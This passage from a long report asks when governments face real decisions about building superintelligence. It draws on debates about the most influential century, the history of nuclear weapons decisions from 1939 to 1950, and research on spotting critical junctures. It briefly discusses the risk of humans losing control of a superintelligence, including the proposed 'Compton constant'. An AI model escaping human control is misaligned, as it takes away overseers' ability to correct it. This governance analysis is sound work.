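MacAskill also argues, without relying on the prior, that people have become more influential over time, mainly because they know more. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, and had no idea how long humanity might last. This person would have done better to leave money to people today than to spend it on the distant future. Even in 1970, nobody had described nuclear winter. MacAskill argues that if knowledge keeps growing, people in later centuries will be able to do more good than people can now.

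Mogensen replies that a donor has to compare spending with investing at the same date. If the good that people can do by spending and the good they can do by investing have both risen tenfold since 1600, a donor today has no more reason to wait than one in 1600, even though the first trend by itself would seem to favour waiting. Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts persuading more people to be altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as spending.

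Applied to AI, the argument about knowledge gives some support to delay. Just as a donor can leave money to wiser people in the future, a society can leave them the decision about superintelligence, but only by not building it yet. If it were built now and the result were irreversible, they would have no decision to make. MacAskill was writing about philanthropy and does not draw this conclusion, which also assumes that a delay would not itself do lasting harm.

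### Karnofsky's "most important century"

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined Anthropic, reached nearly the opposite view in *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 blog series. He argued that AI could automate most of the work that advances science and technology. Because AI systems can be copied, the number of researchers could then grow explosively, and humanity could reach a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation far sooner than most people imagine. Whoever or whatever shaped that civilisation might determine its values for billions of years. Karnofsky put the chance of AI this transformative at more than 10% by 2036 and about two thirds by 2100.

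He answered the objection about coincidence by arguing that every view of humanity's future is strange. Even if people take another 100,000 years to spread through the galaxy, everyone alive now belongs to a tiny early fraction of the galaxy's history. MacAskill also calculates that if the world economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow at some point, so people now live in a rare period of fast change.

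MacAskill considers rapid growth the best argument that we live at the hinge of history, but thinks it applies to the next few thousand years rather than to this century in particular. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls within a particular 10,000 years of fast growth, and that chance is spread evenly over the hundred centuries, each century has only a 0.1% chance. Karnofsky's case for this century depends on his forecasts about AI, which have become more plausible since 2021.

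In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of progress in a decade. At that pace, if Congress took three years to pass a law, the technology it was regulating could change as much as it otherwise would in thirty. They expect a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, governments that use AI to entrench themselves, claims to resources in space, and the treatment of digital minds. They don't think people can leave all of these to more capable AI, because some will have to be settled before it arrives. MacAskill's advice was much more urgent than in 2020, but he still expected many decisions rather than one.

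### Real decisions at ordinary times

A period does not have to be the most influential in history to contain a real decision. MacAskill's comparison between centuries matters to a donor who can wait for a better century, but a government deciding whether to let a company train a dangerous model has to compare the options it has now. If one of them could cause a permanent loss, that loss is no smaller because people in the year 3000 might face a bigger choice. MacAskill himself wrote that even a 0.1% chance of living at the hinge of history might justify spending a lot on preventing extinction.

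Li Si was probably wrong that his was the one moment in ten thousand ages, but it was still a decision point in this report's terms. His ruler had a choice and took his advice. Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BC, and although the dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years, a unified empire remained the model for Chinese government for most of the next two thousand years.

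## What the history of nuclear weapons shows

The atomic bomb is the usual historical example of a society choosing whether to build something dangerous. Its makers knew years in advance that it could change the world, and historians can follow their reasoning through their letters, diaries and minutes. Between the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 and President Truman's approval of the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, people had at least seven chances to stop or change course.

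| Occasion | Who saw a choice | Who could make it | What happened |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1939: whether to publish research on chain reactions | Leo Szilard and a few other physicists | Each research team, separately | A French team published |
| 1942: whether to turn a small study into an industrial project | Vannevar Bush, who ran US wartime research | Bush and President Roosevelt | The US committed itself |
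| 1942: whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere | Edward Teller, Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton | The project's leaders | They calculated that it could not, and continued |
| Late 1944 to May 1945: whether to go on without a German threat | Joseph Rotblat and a few others | Roosevelt, then Truman | Rotblat left, and the work sped up |
| Summer 1945: whether to bomb a city without warning | James Franck, Szilard and other scientists in Chicago | Truman | The US destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
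| 1946: whether to put atomic energy under international control | Many scientists and officials | The US and Soviet governments, together | They did not agree |
| 1949–50: whether to develop the hydrogen bomb | The General Advisory Committee, the government's senior scientific advisers on atomic energy | Truman | He approved it |

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron hit an atom and made it release two more, those two could release four, and so on. In principle, about eighty doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Nobody yet knew of a reaction that behaved this way. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and later gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*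 that Szilard was trying to interest the British military, without success.

Fission turned out to be the reaction Szilard needed. When the news spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week. Szilard asked physicists to keep quiet about it. In March he, Teller and Fermi met to decide whether to publish. Fermi wanted to but was outvoted two to one, and he accepted the result. Physicists in the US, Britain and Denmark agreed to hold back, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. In April they reported in *Nature* that each fission released more than enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project at the war office began immediately afterwards. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard,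 concludes that Joliot-Curie's paper led several powers to start weapons programmes.

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) uses this episode to illustrate the "unilateralist's curse". If any one of several teams can act alone, the team most optimistic about the results decides for everybody. Fermi avoided the problem by accepting a vote, but the vote did not bind Joliot-Curie. His silence would probably have gained only a little time, since three people had reached the same idea in a week.

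Szilard had more success keeping later discoveries secret. He persuaded Fermi not to publish the finding that graphite worked well in a reactor, and persuaded another physicist, Louis Turner, to hold back a paper on what became the plutonium bomb. The Germans had measured graphite wrongly, so they depended on heavy water from Norway, a supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. It is hard to know how much secrecy contributed to this, because Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in 1940 and the Germans apparently didn't notice. MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals.

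In August 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt to get American research moving because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so Szilard was not trying to stop everyone from building one. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and prepare for it. Ord heard the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers thought it conservative to assume that progress would not be faster than expected, and safety experts thought the opposite.

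### The commitment of 1942

Wellerstein told Grace that the letter to Roosevelt made little difference, although it is often described as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. The letter led to a committee that paid for modest experiments, and by about 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort during the war. British scientists then worked out that the US could build one fairly easily, and sent a report saying so. The committee's chairman filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out what had happened and persuaded several influential Americans, including Bush.

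Bush took control of the research and pushed for full production in late 1942. He told Roosevelt's government that the project would cost $400 million and start producing bombs around the end of 1944. It cost about $2 billion, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. According to Ord, the US spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years after September 1942 as in the three years before.

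This was a real decision point, and the easiest time for the US to decline the bomb. Bush and Roosevelt knew what they were choosing, had the power to refuse, and would find it much harder to stop once they had built the factories. They went ahead mainly because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided in the same year not to expand its own programme. Britain also gave up its attempt to build a bomb alone during the war and sent its scientists to join the Americans. Both countries held back in 1942 because the bomb looked too expensive or too distant, not because anyone thought it wrong.

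### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. It might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would make more nuclei fuse until the fire had spread around the world. Oppenheimer took this concern to Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton later recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

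The fire can spread only if fusion in hot nitrogen produces energy faster than the nitrogen loses it as radiation, which escapes instead of heating the air nearby. Hans Bethe and others quickly found that Teller's assumptions were too pessimistic. In 1946, Teller and two colleagues wrote up a fuller calculation showing that the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, even if nuclei reacted as readily as they plausibly could.

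There are good reasons to doubt the common claim that Compton set an acceptable risk of three in a million. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. But Buck was writing for a popular magazine about events seventeen years earlier, and the 1946 calculation contains no such probability. Bethe later insisted that there had never been a probability to discuss, because ignition was impossible. In his memoir, published three years before Buck's article, Compton wrote instead that the bombs must never be made unless the physicists firmly concluded that the bombs could not set fire to the air or the sea.

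The doubtful figure still has influence. In 2025 Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT named the "Compton constant" after it. The constant is the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence, and Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate theirs. That may be a good idea, but the Manhattan Project is poor evidence that anyone has ever worked this way.

Ord is glad that the physicists took the danger seriously, but he thinks they checked it under bad conditions. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people checking wanted the bomb to work. In 1954, a team with more time and knowledge made a serious mistake about fusion in the Castle Bravo test. They assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion, but it did, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

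A mistake of that kind can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance the physicists made a serious error, and a one in a thousand chance of ignition if they did. That adds a risk of ten in a million, over three times the figure attributed to Compton. Ord suggests the project could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against proceeding, and a second group to repeat the analysis independently.

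The physicists who considered in 1942 whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere had a great advantage over anyone assessing superintelligence. They knew the relevant laws well enough to compare the energy the reaction would release with the energy it would lose, and the result left a margin for error, whereas nobody has an equation for predicting whether an AI system will stay under control.

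### Germany's defeat and Rotblat's departure

Many scientists joined the project only because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Otto Frisch, whose 1940 memorandum with Rudolf Peierls began the British programme, later explained that some German scientists had very probably had the same idea. Einstein said after the war that he "would have done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail.

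Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined for this reason too. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its attempt to build a bomb, and he left before the end of the year. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project on moral grounds once the German threat had gone. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure put no pressure on anyone else. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, could publicly give his reasons for leaving Anthropic.

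Rotblat later wrote that some of the colleagues he talked to stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, others because they thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few because they worried about their careers. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) sees AI researchers who fear their own work as being in a similar position. He describes meeting a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50% and explained that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

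Klare treats Germany's surrender in May 1945 as the original Oppenheimer moment, because it removed the first motive for the project, fear of a German bomb, and the leaders at Los Alamos sped up anyway. That is fair, though ending the war with Japan was still a motive. It is odder that nobody had checked the first motive for so long. Germany had scaled back its programme in 1942, but the Americans and British did surprisingly little spying on it until Allied troops were in Europe. Ord thinks some scientists might have stopped work if they had known. By June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, and nobody had the job of asking whether its original reason still applied.

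### The scientists' advice in 1945

In 1941, Roosevelt decided to leave nuclear policy to a small group of senior officials, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake because the scientists were doing much of the best thinking on the subject. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee in May 1945. According to the Nuclear Museum, its official task was to study wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research and legislation. A separate Target Committee, which General Leslie Groves had created that spring, was already advising on how to use the bomb. Neither committee had been asked to start by considering whether to use it. The Interim Committee did discuss the bomb's use, and on 1 June it recommended dropping it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

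Ten days later a group of scientists in Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, argued against this. The Franck Report warned that the US would lose the trust it needed to prevent a nuclear arms race if it launched a surprise attack. The group proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on an uninhabited island, in front of observers from other countries. The Interim Committee's scientific panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, considered this and other ideas for a demonstration. They reluctantly concluded that none of them was likely to end the war.

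On 17 July 1945, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the full surrender terms and still refused them. The petition never reached him. Shortly before becoming secretary of state, James Byrnes had told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for the $2 billion spent on the bomb.

By 1945 the choice had also narrowed from whether to have a bomb, as in 1942, to whether and how to use one that was nearly finished. The Franck Report accurately predicted the arms race, but even if Truman had followed its advice, the Americans would have had the bomb and the Soviets would have known about it, because spies had been sending Moscow details of it for years.

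### What Truman decided

A U.S. Army history says that Truman made the decision to use the bomb and adds, "There was never any doubt of that." Many historians now question this. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, lists as an open question whether Truman made a decision "in a robust sense" or inherited one.

Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, described Truman's role as "noninterference", a decision "not to upset the existing plans". Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, agrees, and argues that Truman didn't understand the plans either. Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, less than two weeks after becoming president. It lasted no more than 45 minutes, though Groves's memo alone was 23 pages long. Groves later recalled, in an account Wellerstein cites in *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents*, that Truman kept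 interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers.

Before Hiroshima, Truman's only real decision about using the bomb was to support Stimson in removing Kyoto, the old capital, from the target list. Wellerstein thinks Truman misunderstood this as a choice between a city and a military base. On 25 July Truman wrote in his diary that "military objectives and soldiers and sailors are the target", not women and children. He probably didn't learn that Hiroshima was a city until 8 August, two days after the bomb destroyed it. He also seems not to have known that a second bomb was coming so soon. A telegram of 24 July gave dates of about 6 August and about 24 August for bombs "of tested type", but omitted the untested type dropped on Hiroshima.

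Truman intervened on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves reported in a memo that day that another bomb would be ready within about a week. General George Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to drop the bomb without the president's express authority. That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop because he couldn't bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people.

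Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars read the diary differently, and Truman may have been reassuring himself about something he half knew. Groves's recollections are also self-serving, since playing down Truman's part makes Groves's own look larger. But the claim that Truman mostly let the plans go ahead does not depend on what he believed about Hiroshima. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, writes that the project was already proceeding without presidential direction when Truman took office, and that his main role was to not intervene.

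The order of 10 August shows that Truman had the power to stop the bombing all along, but no adviser had presented it to him as a choice. This is a more worrying precedent for AI than the familiar account of a president agonising over a terrible decision, because a government could pass a decision point without anyone in authority noticing, just by letting existing plans continue.

### International control

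The Danish physicist Niels Bohr saw earlier than almost anyone that the bomb would start an arms race. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating control of the bomb. Churchill dismissed the idea. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says that Bohr only thought he had, and that their meeting mainly left Roosevelt wondering whether Bohr was a security risk.

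After Hiroshima the idea of international control became respectable. In March 1946 a committee led by David Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, published a plan that Oppenheimer had helped to write. The committee thought that inspections alone would never be enough. Under its plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. It would spread the plants among many countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their territory, none would gain a large advantage. The US would hand over its bombs in stages.

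Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch changed the plan to remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters, promise "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and ask for a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium supplies, and that the US was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. The Soviets proposed the reverse order, in which all countries would first destroy their bombs within three months, though only the US had any. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet support the plan failed.

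Zaidi and Dafoe think that failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The hardest problem was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets that Stalin considered vital to his country's security. Better diplomacy would probably not have solved this.

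Zaidi and Dafoe's account offers some encouragement to people who want a treaty on superintelligence. For more than a year, US officials seriously considered giving up the bomb while their country was the only one that had it. Zaidi and Dafoe think this happened because the bomb was so spectacular and the world had just been through a terrible war. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a more modest lesson, that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Governments did create something like this in 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had much weaker powers than the authority proposed in 1946.

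The Soviets mainly objected to the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Chinese commentary of September 2026 similarly described a slowdown in AI as an "asymmetric brake".

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before most American planners had expected it. Some scientists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful. The General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October and unanimously advised against an all-out effort to build one. Six members said that the US should never produce such a weapon. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it an evil thing in any light, and wanted the US to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop one. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because nobody could perfect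 the weapon without testing it, and other countries would probably detect the test.

The hydrogen bomb presented perhaps the clearest decision point of the whole period. The weapon did not exist, and nobody yet knew how to make it work. President Truman's own advisers had told him that he could refuse to build it, and had suggested how to find out whether the Soviets were refusing too. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that work would go ahead. By one account, in a final meeting that lasted seven minutes, he asked whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and said that in that case the US had no choice.

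Truman felt in 1950 that the US had to pursue the hydrogen bomb because the Soviet Union could build one too. Scott Bessent used nearly the same argument in 2026 when he said that the US couldn't pause AI because China wouldn't. Truman's reasoning was not obviously wrong. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since the late 1940s, and they tested a partial version in 1953 and a true one in 1955. American restraint might have changed nothing, but nobody knows, because Truman never tried the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed against building the bomb. His decision is a warning to people who hope that recognising a decision point will be enough, because he recognised one and still felt that he had no choice.

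### Hatz's review of the comparison with AI

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and sorted them into four problem areas.

| Problem area | What writers look back to | A lesson some of them draw |
|--|--|--|
| Early development and governance | Fission research, the Manhattan Project, the Baruch Plan | Secrets leak, and a crisis can briefly make radical proposals possible |
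| International security | Arms races and nuclear deterrence | A threat to sabotage data centres might deter a country from trying to dominate through superintelligence |
| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Software is hard to inspect, so governments should control chips |
| Safety regulation within a country | Nuclear power regulators and liability law | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set level |

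These writers point to fairly general similarities. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to rival powers and could cause harm on a global scale. The differences are more specific. AI is software rather than a physical material, it is advancing faster, private companies lead its development, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

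Hatz found that much of the value of comparing AI to nuclear weapons does not depend on the two being closely alike. Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence, that help people say exactly how a contest over AI would differ. It shows what not to do, including policies that worked for uranium but would fail for software. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once considered an international monopoly on dangerous atomic work.

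This is only partly persuasive. Hatz included only works that used a nuclear case to recommend something about AI, so their writers had already decided that the comparison was worth making. The review therefore shows how people use the analogy, but not whether it leads them to better policies than they would otherwise have chosen. A concept borrowed from the Cold War can also mislead. Hatz notes that scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, but politicians still use it.

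Despite wartime security and a remote desert laboratory, the Manhattan Project's key ideas leaked to the Soviets within about two months to two years. Ord concludes that if an AI company left safety work until just before it reached general intelligence, its rivals would be close behind and it would have almost no time for that work. This warning bears on Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead to gain time for alignment. It would not apply if rivals lacked the chips to use what they stole, but it is a good reason not to plan around a long lead.

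### The differences that matter for a decision

Four differences affect whether anyone could make a decision about AI, and not all of them make it harder.

States funded and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, and Roosevelt could have ended the American project by refusing to fund it. An American president who wanted to stop AI development would have to stop several companies with their own money, lawyers and customers, which would probably require a new law. But private development also makes the choice easier to see, because the companies sell their models to the public and their employees argue openly. The government can also judge the work without having done it, whereas in 1945 General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, helped plan the bombings and briefed the president on both.

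AI is also useful for almost everything. Civilian life did not depend on atomic bombs, so the US could have refused them without giving up much in peacetime. Even then, the planners of 1946 did not want to ban nuclear technology outright, because they hoped for cheap electricity and new medicines. The pressure to continue with AI is stronger because people already depend on it. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI has no obvious level beyond which more of it stops being an advantage, whereas additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can survive an attack and strike back. Two nuclear powers could therefore eventually agree that they had enough weapons.

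On the other hand, Truman never had to worry that his bombs would act on their own. In 1946 the US and the Soviet Union would each have been glad to be the only country with nuclear weapons, which is partly why neither would compromise. The risk of losing control of a superintelligence would give governments a reason to hold back that neither country had then, but only if they believed the risk was real.

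AI has not yet had a Hiroshima to convince people of its dangers. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed people in the industry, but it killed nobody, and people still disagree about what it means. Even a clearer demonstration might achieve less than people expect. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed sixteen months after Hiroshima, when everyone knew what the bomb could do. Hiroshima also came too late to help anyone decide whether to build the first bomb. From 1939 to 1945, scientists and officials had to act on calculations and arguments, as people who worry about superintelligence do now.

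Finally, nuclear weapons have an unusually clear threshold, because a mass of plutonium either sustains an explosive chain reaction or it doesn't. The United States crossed that threshold on 16 July 1945, when it exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. The decision to cross it was less clear. In *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, the historian Anders (1988) looked for the document in which a president authorised the test. He found the record elusive and suggested that any approval may have come gradually, as the scientists learned more.

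AI has no equivalent of Trinity, the first nuclear test. A single large explosion would have broken the nuclear pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, but no single event would show that a company had broken a pledge not to build superintelligence.

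## How a decision point could be recognised in advance

The lack of a test like Trinity may not be unique to AI. Some scholars think nobody can identify a turning point in advance, because only later events make it one.

The philosopher Arthur Danto made this argument in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened so far and can analyse it without limit. Even this chronicler could not have written in 1618 that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew yet that the fighting would last thirty years. The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued similarly in *Time Matters* (2001) that a change of direction counts as a turning point only after the new direction has lasted for a while, because until then it could be a temporary fluctuation.

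Recognising a decision point means seeing that some options will soon be lost and that somebody could still preserve them. Danto and Abbott are right about what historians can say, but a person making a choice needs to know less than a historian. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that an operation is irreversible without knowing how the rest of the patient's life will go.

### What diplomats thought was important

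In *Predicting History* (2019), Risi, Sharma, Watts and two co-authors tested Danto's claim on 1,952,029 cables sent between the US State Department and its posts abroad from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them for the official documentary history of American foreign policy. The researchers examined whether these were the cables that had looked important at the time.

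Nobody had asked the diplomats for their opinions, so the researchers inferred them from 22 pieces of information attached to the cables, such as the level of secrecy and whether the sender had marked the message for the president or secretary of state. They combined these into a score for each cable.

The score did well on an easy test with equal numbers of historic and ordinary cables. It reached 0.86 on a measure that rewards finding historic cables and penalises false alarms. A perfect result is 1, and calling every cable historic would give 0.67. On the whole archive, which has 1,132 ordinary cables for each historic one, the result was only 0.05.

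The researchers also built a machine-learning model to stand in for Danto's chronicler. They gave it the text of every cable, trained it on the historians' choices for 1973–78, and used it to predict those for 1979.

| Predictions for 1979 | Cables flagged as historic | Flagged cables the historians chose | Chosen cables missed |
|--|--|--|--|
| Score based on the diplomats' markings | 770 | 17 | 151 |
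| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 141 |

A cable flagged by the diplomats' score was about forty times as likely as a random one to end up in the official history, so their impressions had some predictive value. But 753 of the 770 flagged cables did not end up there. Matthew Connelly, who co-wrote the paper, described "a kind of narcissism of the present" to Scientific American.

The model made fewer false alarms, and 83 of the 173 were about the same subjects as cables the historians did choose. If those 83 are counted as correct, the model was right slightly more than half the time when it flagged a cable. It still missed most of the historic cables. It gave one of its lowest scores to an unclassified, administrative-looking message about the department's policy against hiring gay people, which scholars now see as part of the history of gay rights. This closely fits Danto's point, because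 later events made the message important.

Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct". Their results suggest that people could be right that AI matters more than most issues governments deal with, which is like the easy version of the task, and still be very bad at picking out the one model, accident or resignation that decides what happens. The comparison is loose. Diplomats didn't spend months studying each cable, and historians may choose a document because it illustrates an event well, even if it changed nothing.

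### Critical junctures

The concept of a critical juncture, which Nagar and Eaves apply to AI, depends less on the judgement of later historians. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen define it more exactly as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect an outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. The period must be short compared with its effects, so a decade can be a critical juncture for something that happens a century later, but not for something that happens the following year.

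Their clearest example is January 1933 in Germany. The historian Henry Turner found that about a dozen people had decisive influence that month and could have chosen something other than a Nazi government. A military regime was still possible, though a full return to democracy was not. Their choices that month led to a regime that lasted twelve years.

A juncture is critical for a particular institution or decision. A crisis can remake a country's political parties without changing its courts, for example. The question "Is AI at a critical juncture?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a decision. The decision whether to let AI systems train their successors may have a very different deadline from the decision about how to tax the companies that own them.

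Capoccia and Kelemen, unlike Abbott, do not require a change for a period to be critical. A period still counts if people seriously considered a change and narrowly rejected it. Historians who study only periods when things changed will miss these cases and may misjudge which decisions mattered. The same mistake is easy to make about AI, because if governments restrained developers and no disaster followed, many people would conclude that there had never been any danger.

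Capoccia and Kelemen judge how critical a period was by two measures. The *probability jump* is how much the period raised the chance of the outcome, with extra weight if the outcome ended up nearly certain. They count from the lowest point before or during the period, so a democracy whose chance of survival fell from 90% to 30% in a crisis and then recovered to 90% gets a jump of 60 points, although nothing changed in the end. *Temporal leverage* is how long the effects took to play out, divided by the length of the period itself. They suggest one way to combine the two:

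score = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − ln *p*₁) × ln(*T*₁ / *T*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the lowest chance of the outcome, *p*₁ is the chance once the period is over, *T*₀ is the length of the period, *T*₁ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm stops events from scoring highly just because they are very old.

Suppose the outcome is a working US–Chinese limit on AI training, ten years after the period ends. The figures below are invented.

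| Period | Chance of the limit | Calculation | Score |
|--|--|--|--|
| Six months of talks | Rises from 10% to 60% | 0.33 × ln 20 | 0.99 |
| Five years of talks | Rises from 10% to 60% | 0.33 × ln 2 | 0.23 |
| Six months of talks when agreement is already likely | Rises from 90% to 95% | 0.05 × ln 20 | 0.14 |

The third set of talks matters least, though it might get the most attention because it includes the signing ceremony. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to make arguments about history clearer, and do not expect anyone to calculate real scores. It would be even harder to use in advance, when nobody knows *p*₁.

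Capoccia and Kelemen's history of European law suggests that a critical moment may not look important at the time. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives people rights they can use in national courts, and that it overrides national law. These are the court's most famous rulings, but it had the motive and opportunity to make them later if it hadn't done so then. Capoccia and Kelemen think a clause in the 1958 Treaty of Rome mattered more. It let national courts send questions to the European court, which brought that court a steady flow of cases and won it allies among national judges. A low-level German customs official had suggested the clause, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects.

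Some changes have no critical juncture. When pressure builds slowly, a system may eventually pass a tipping point and change fast, but the people present at that point may have no more influence than those who came before them. AI development could go this way if laboratories hand over research to AI systems one task at a time, in which case nobody could identify a particular month when it made sense to decide whether to proceed.

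### Detecting a juncture while it happens

In *The World Changed Today!*, the political scientist Sidney Tarrow (2017) argues that small legal changes can't be predicted from the shock that sets them off. On the morning of 11 September 2001, he phoned a colleague and said, "the world changed today!" Looking back, he thinks he was right, but admits that he was reacting to the horror of the falling towers more than analysing anything. He had no idea that private companies with government contracts would later use the state secrets doctrine to avoid disclosing evidence in patent and employment disputes.

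Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman (2024) are more hopeful in *Experiments About Institutions*. They think researchers can spot a critical juncture as it happens by asking people what political institutions they expect to have in future. If the answers vary widely, or many people are unsure, several futures are probably still possible.

One test of this used a survey in which NATO asked about 11,500 Afghans every quarter whether the national army would defeat its opponents, mainly the Taliban, in the next few years. A victory would have kept the elected republic, and a defeat would have brought back the theocracy. In September 2008, 39% expected the army to win, 23% expected it to lose and 34% were unsure. Expectations of a Taliban defeat rose by about eight points after a leak about American reinforcements, and fell by nearly as much when people learned that troops would leave.

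The beliefs also seemed to affect behaviour. More people took disputes to state courts in districts with more confidence in the army. This link was weaker where people disagreed, since winning a case in a state court is of little use if your neighbour expects the state to disappear.

The survey detected real uncertainty, but no one could have used it to tell when to act. Opinion stayed divided throughout the eight years of data, and Callen and his co-authors describe Afghanistan as plausibly at a critical juncture from 2001 to 2021, a period too long to pinpoint when to decide. They acknowledge that identifying a juncture in real time is difficult. The survey also can't show who had the power to choose.

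Callen, Levy and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to newspapers in a later paper, *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold*. They trained a language model to recognise uncertainty about institutions and ran it on the archive of the Times of London, which holds 11.95 million articles from 1800 to 2019. Their index for 1900 to 2019 signalled the First World War earlier than established measures of geopolitical and economic risk. It also puts recent institutional uncertainty in the US and UK as high as in the early 1940s. The archive ends in 2019, so today's AI systems can have contributed little to that uncertainty.

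A false alarm is hard to define for this index. If uncertainty rises and nothing changes, the period may have been a near miss, which the definition allows. Allowing near misses is sensible for historians, but a government deciding whether to act on a warning needs to know how often no change followed similar warnings.

A similar survey about AI could ask people every few months who will control the most capable systems in five years, or whether human researchers will still be directing their development. The answers would surely vary a lot. This would be useful evidence that people think the future is open, but people can be uncertain about something nobody can change.

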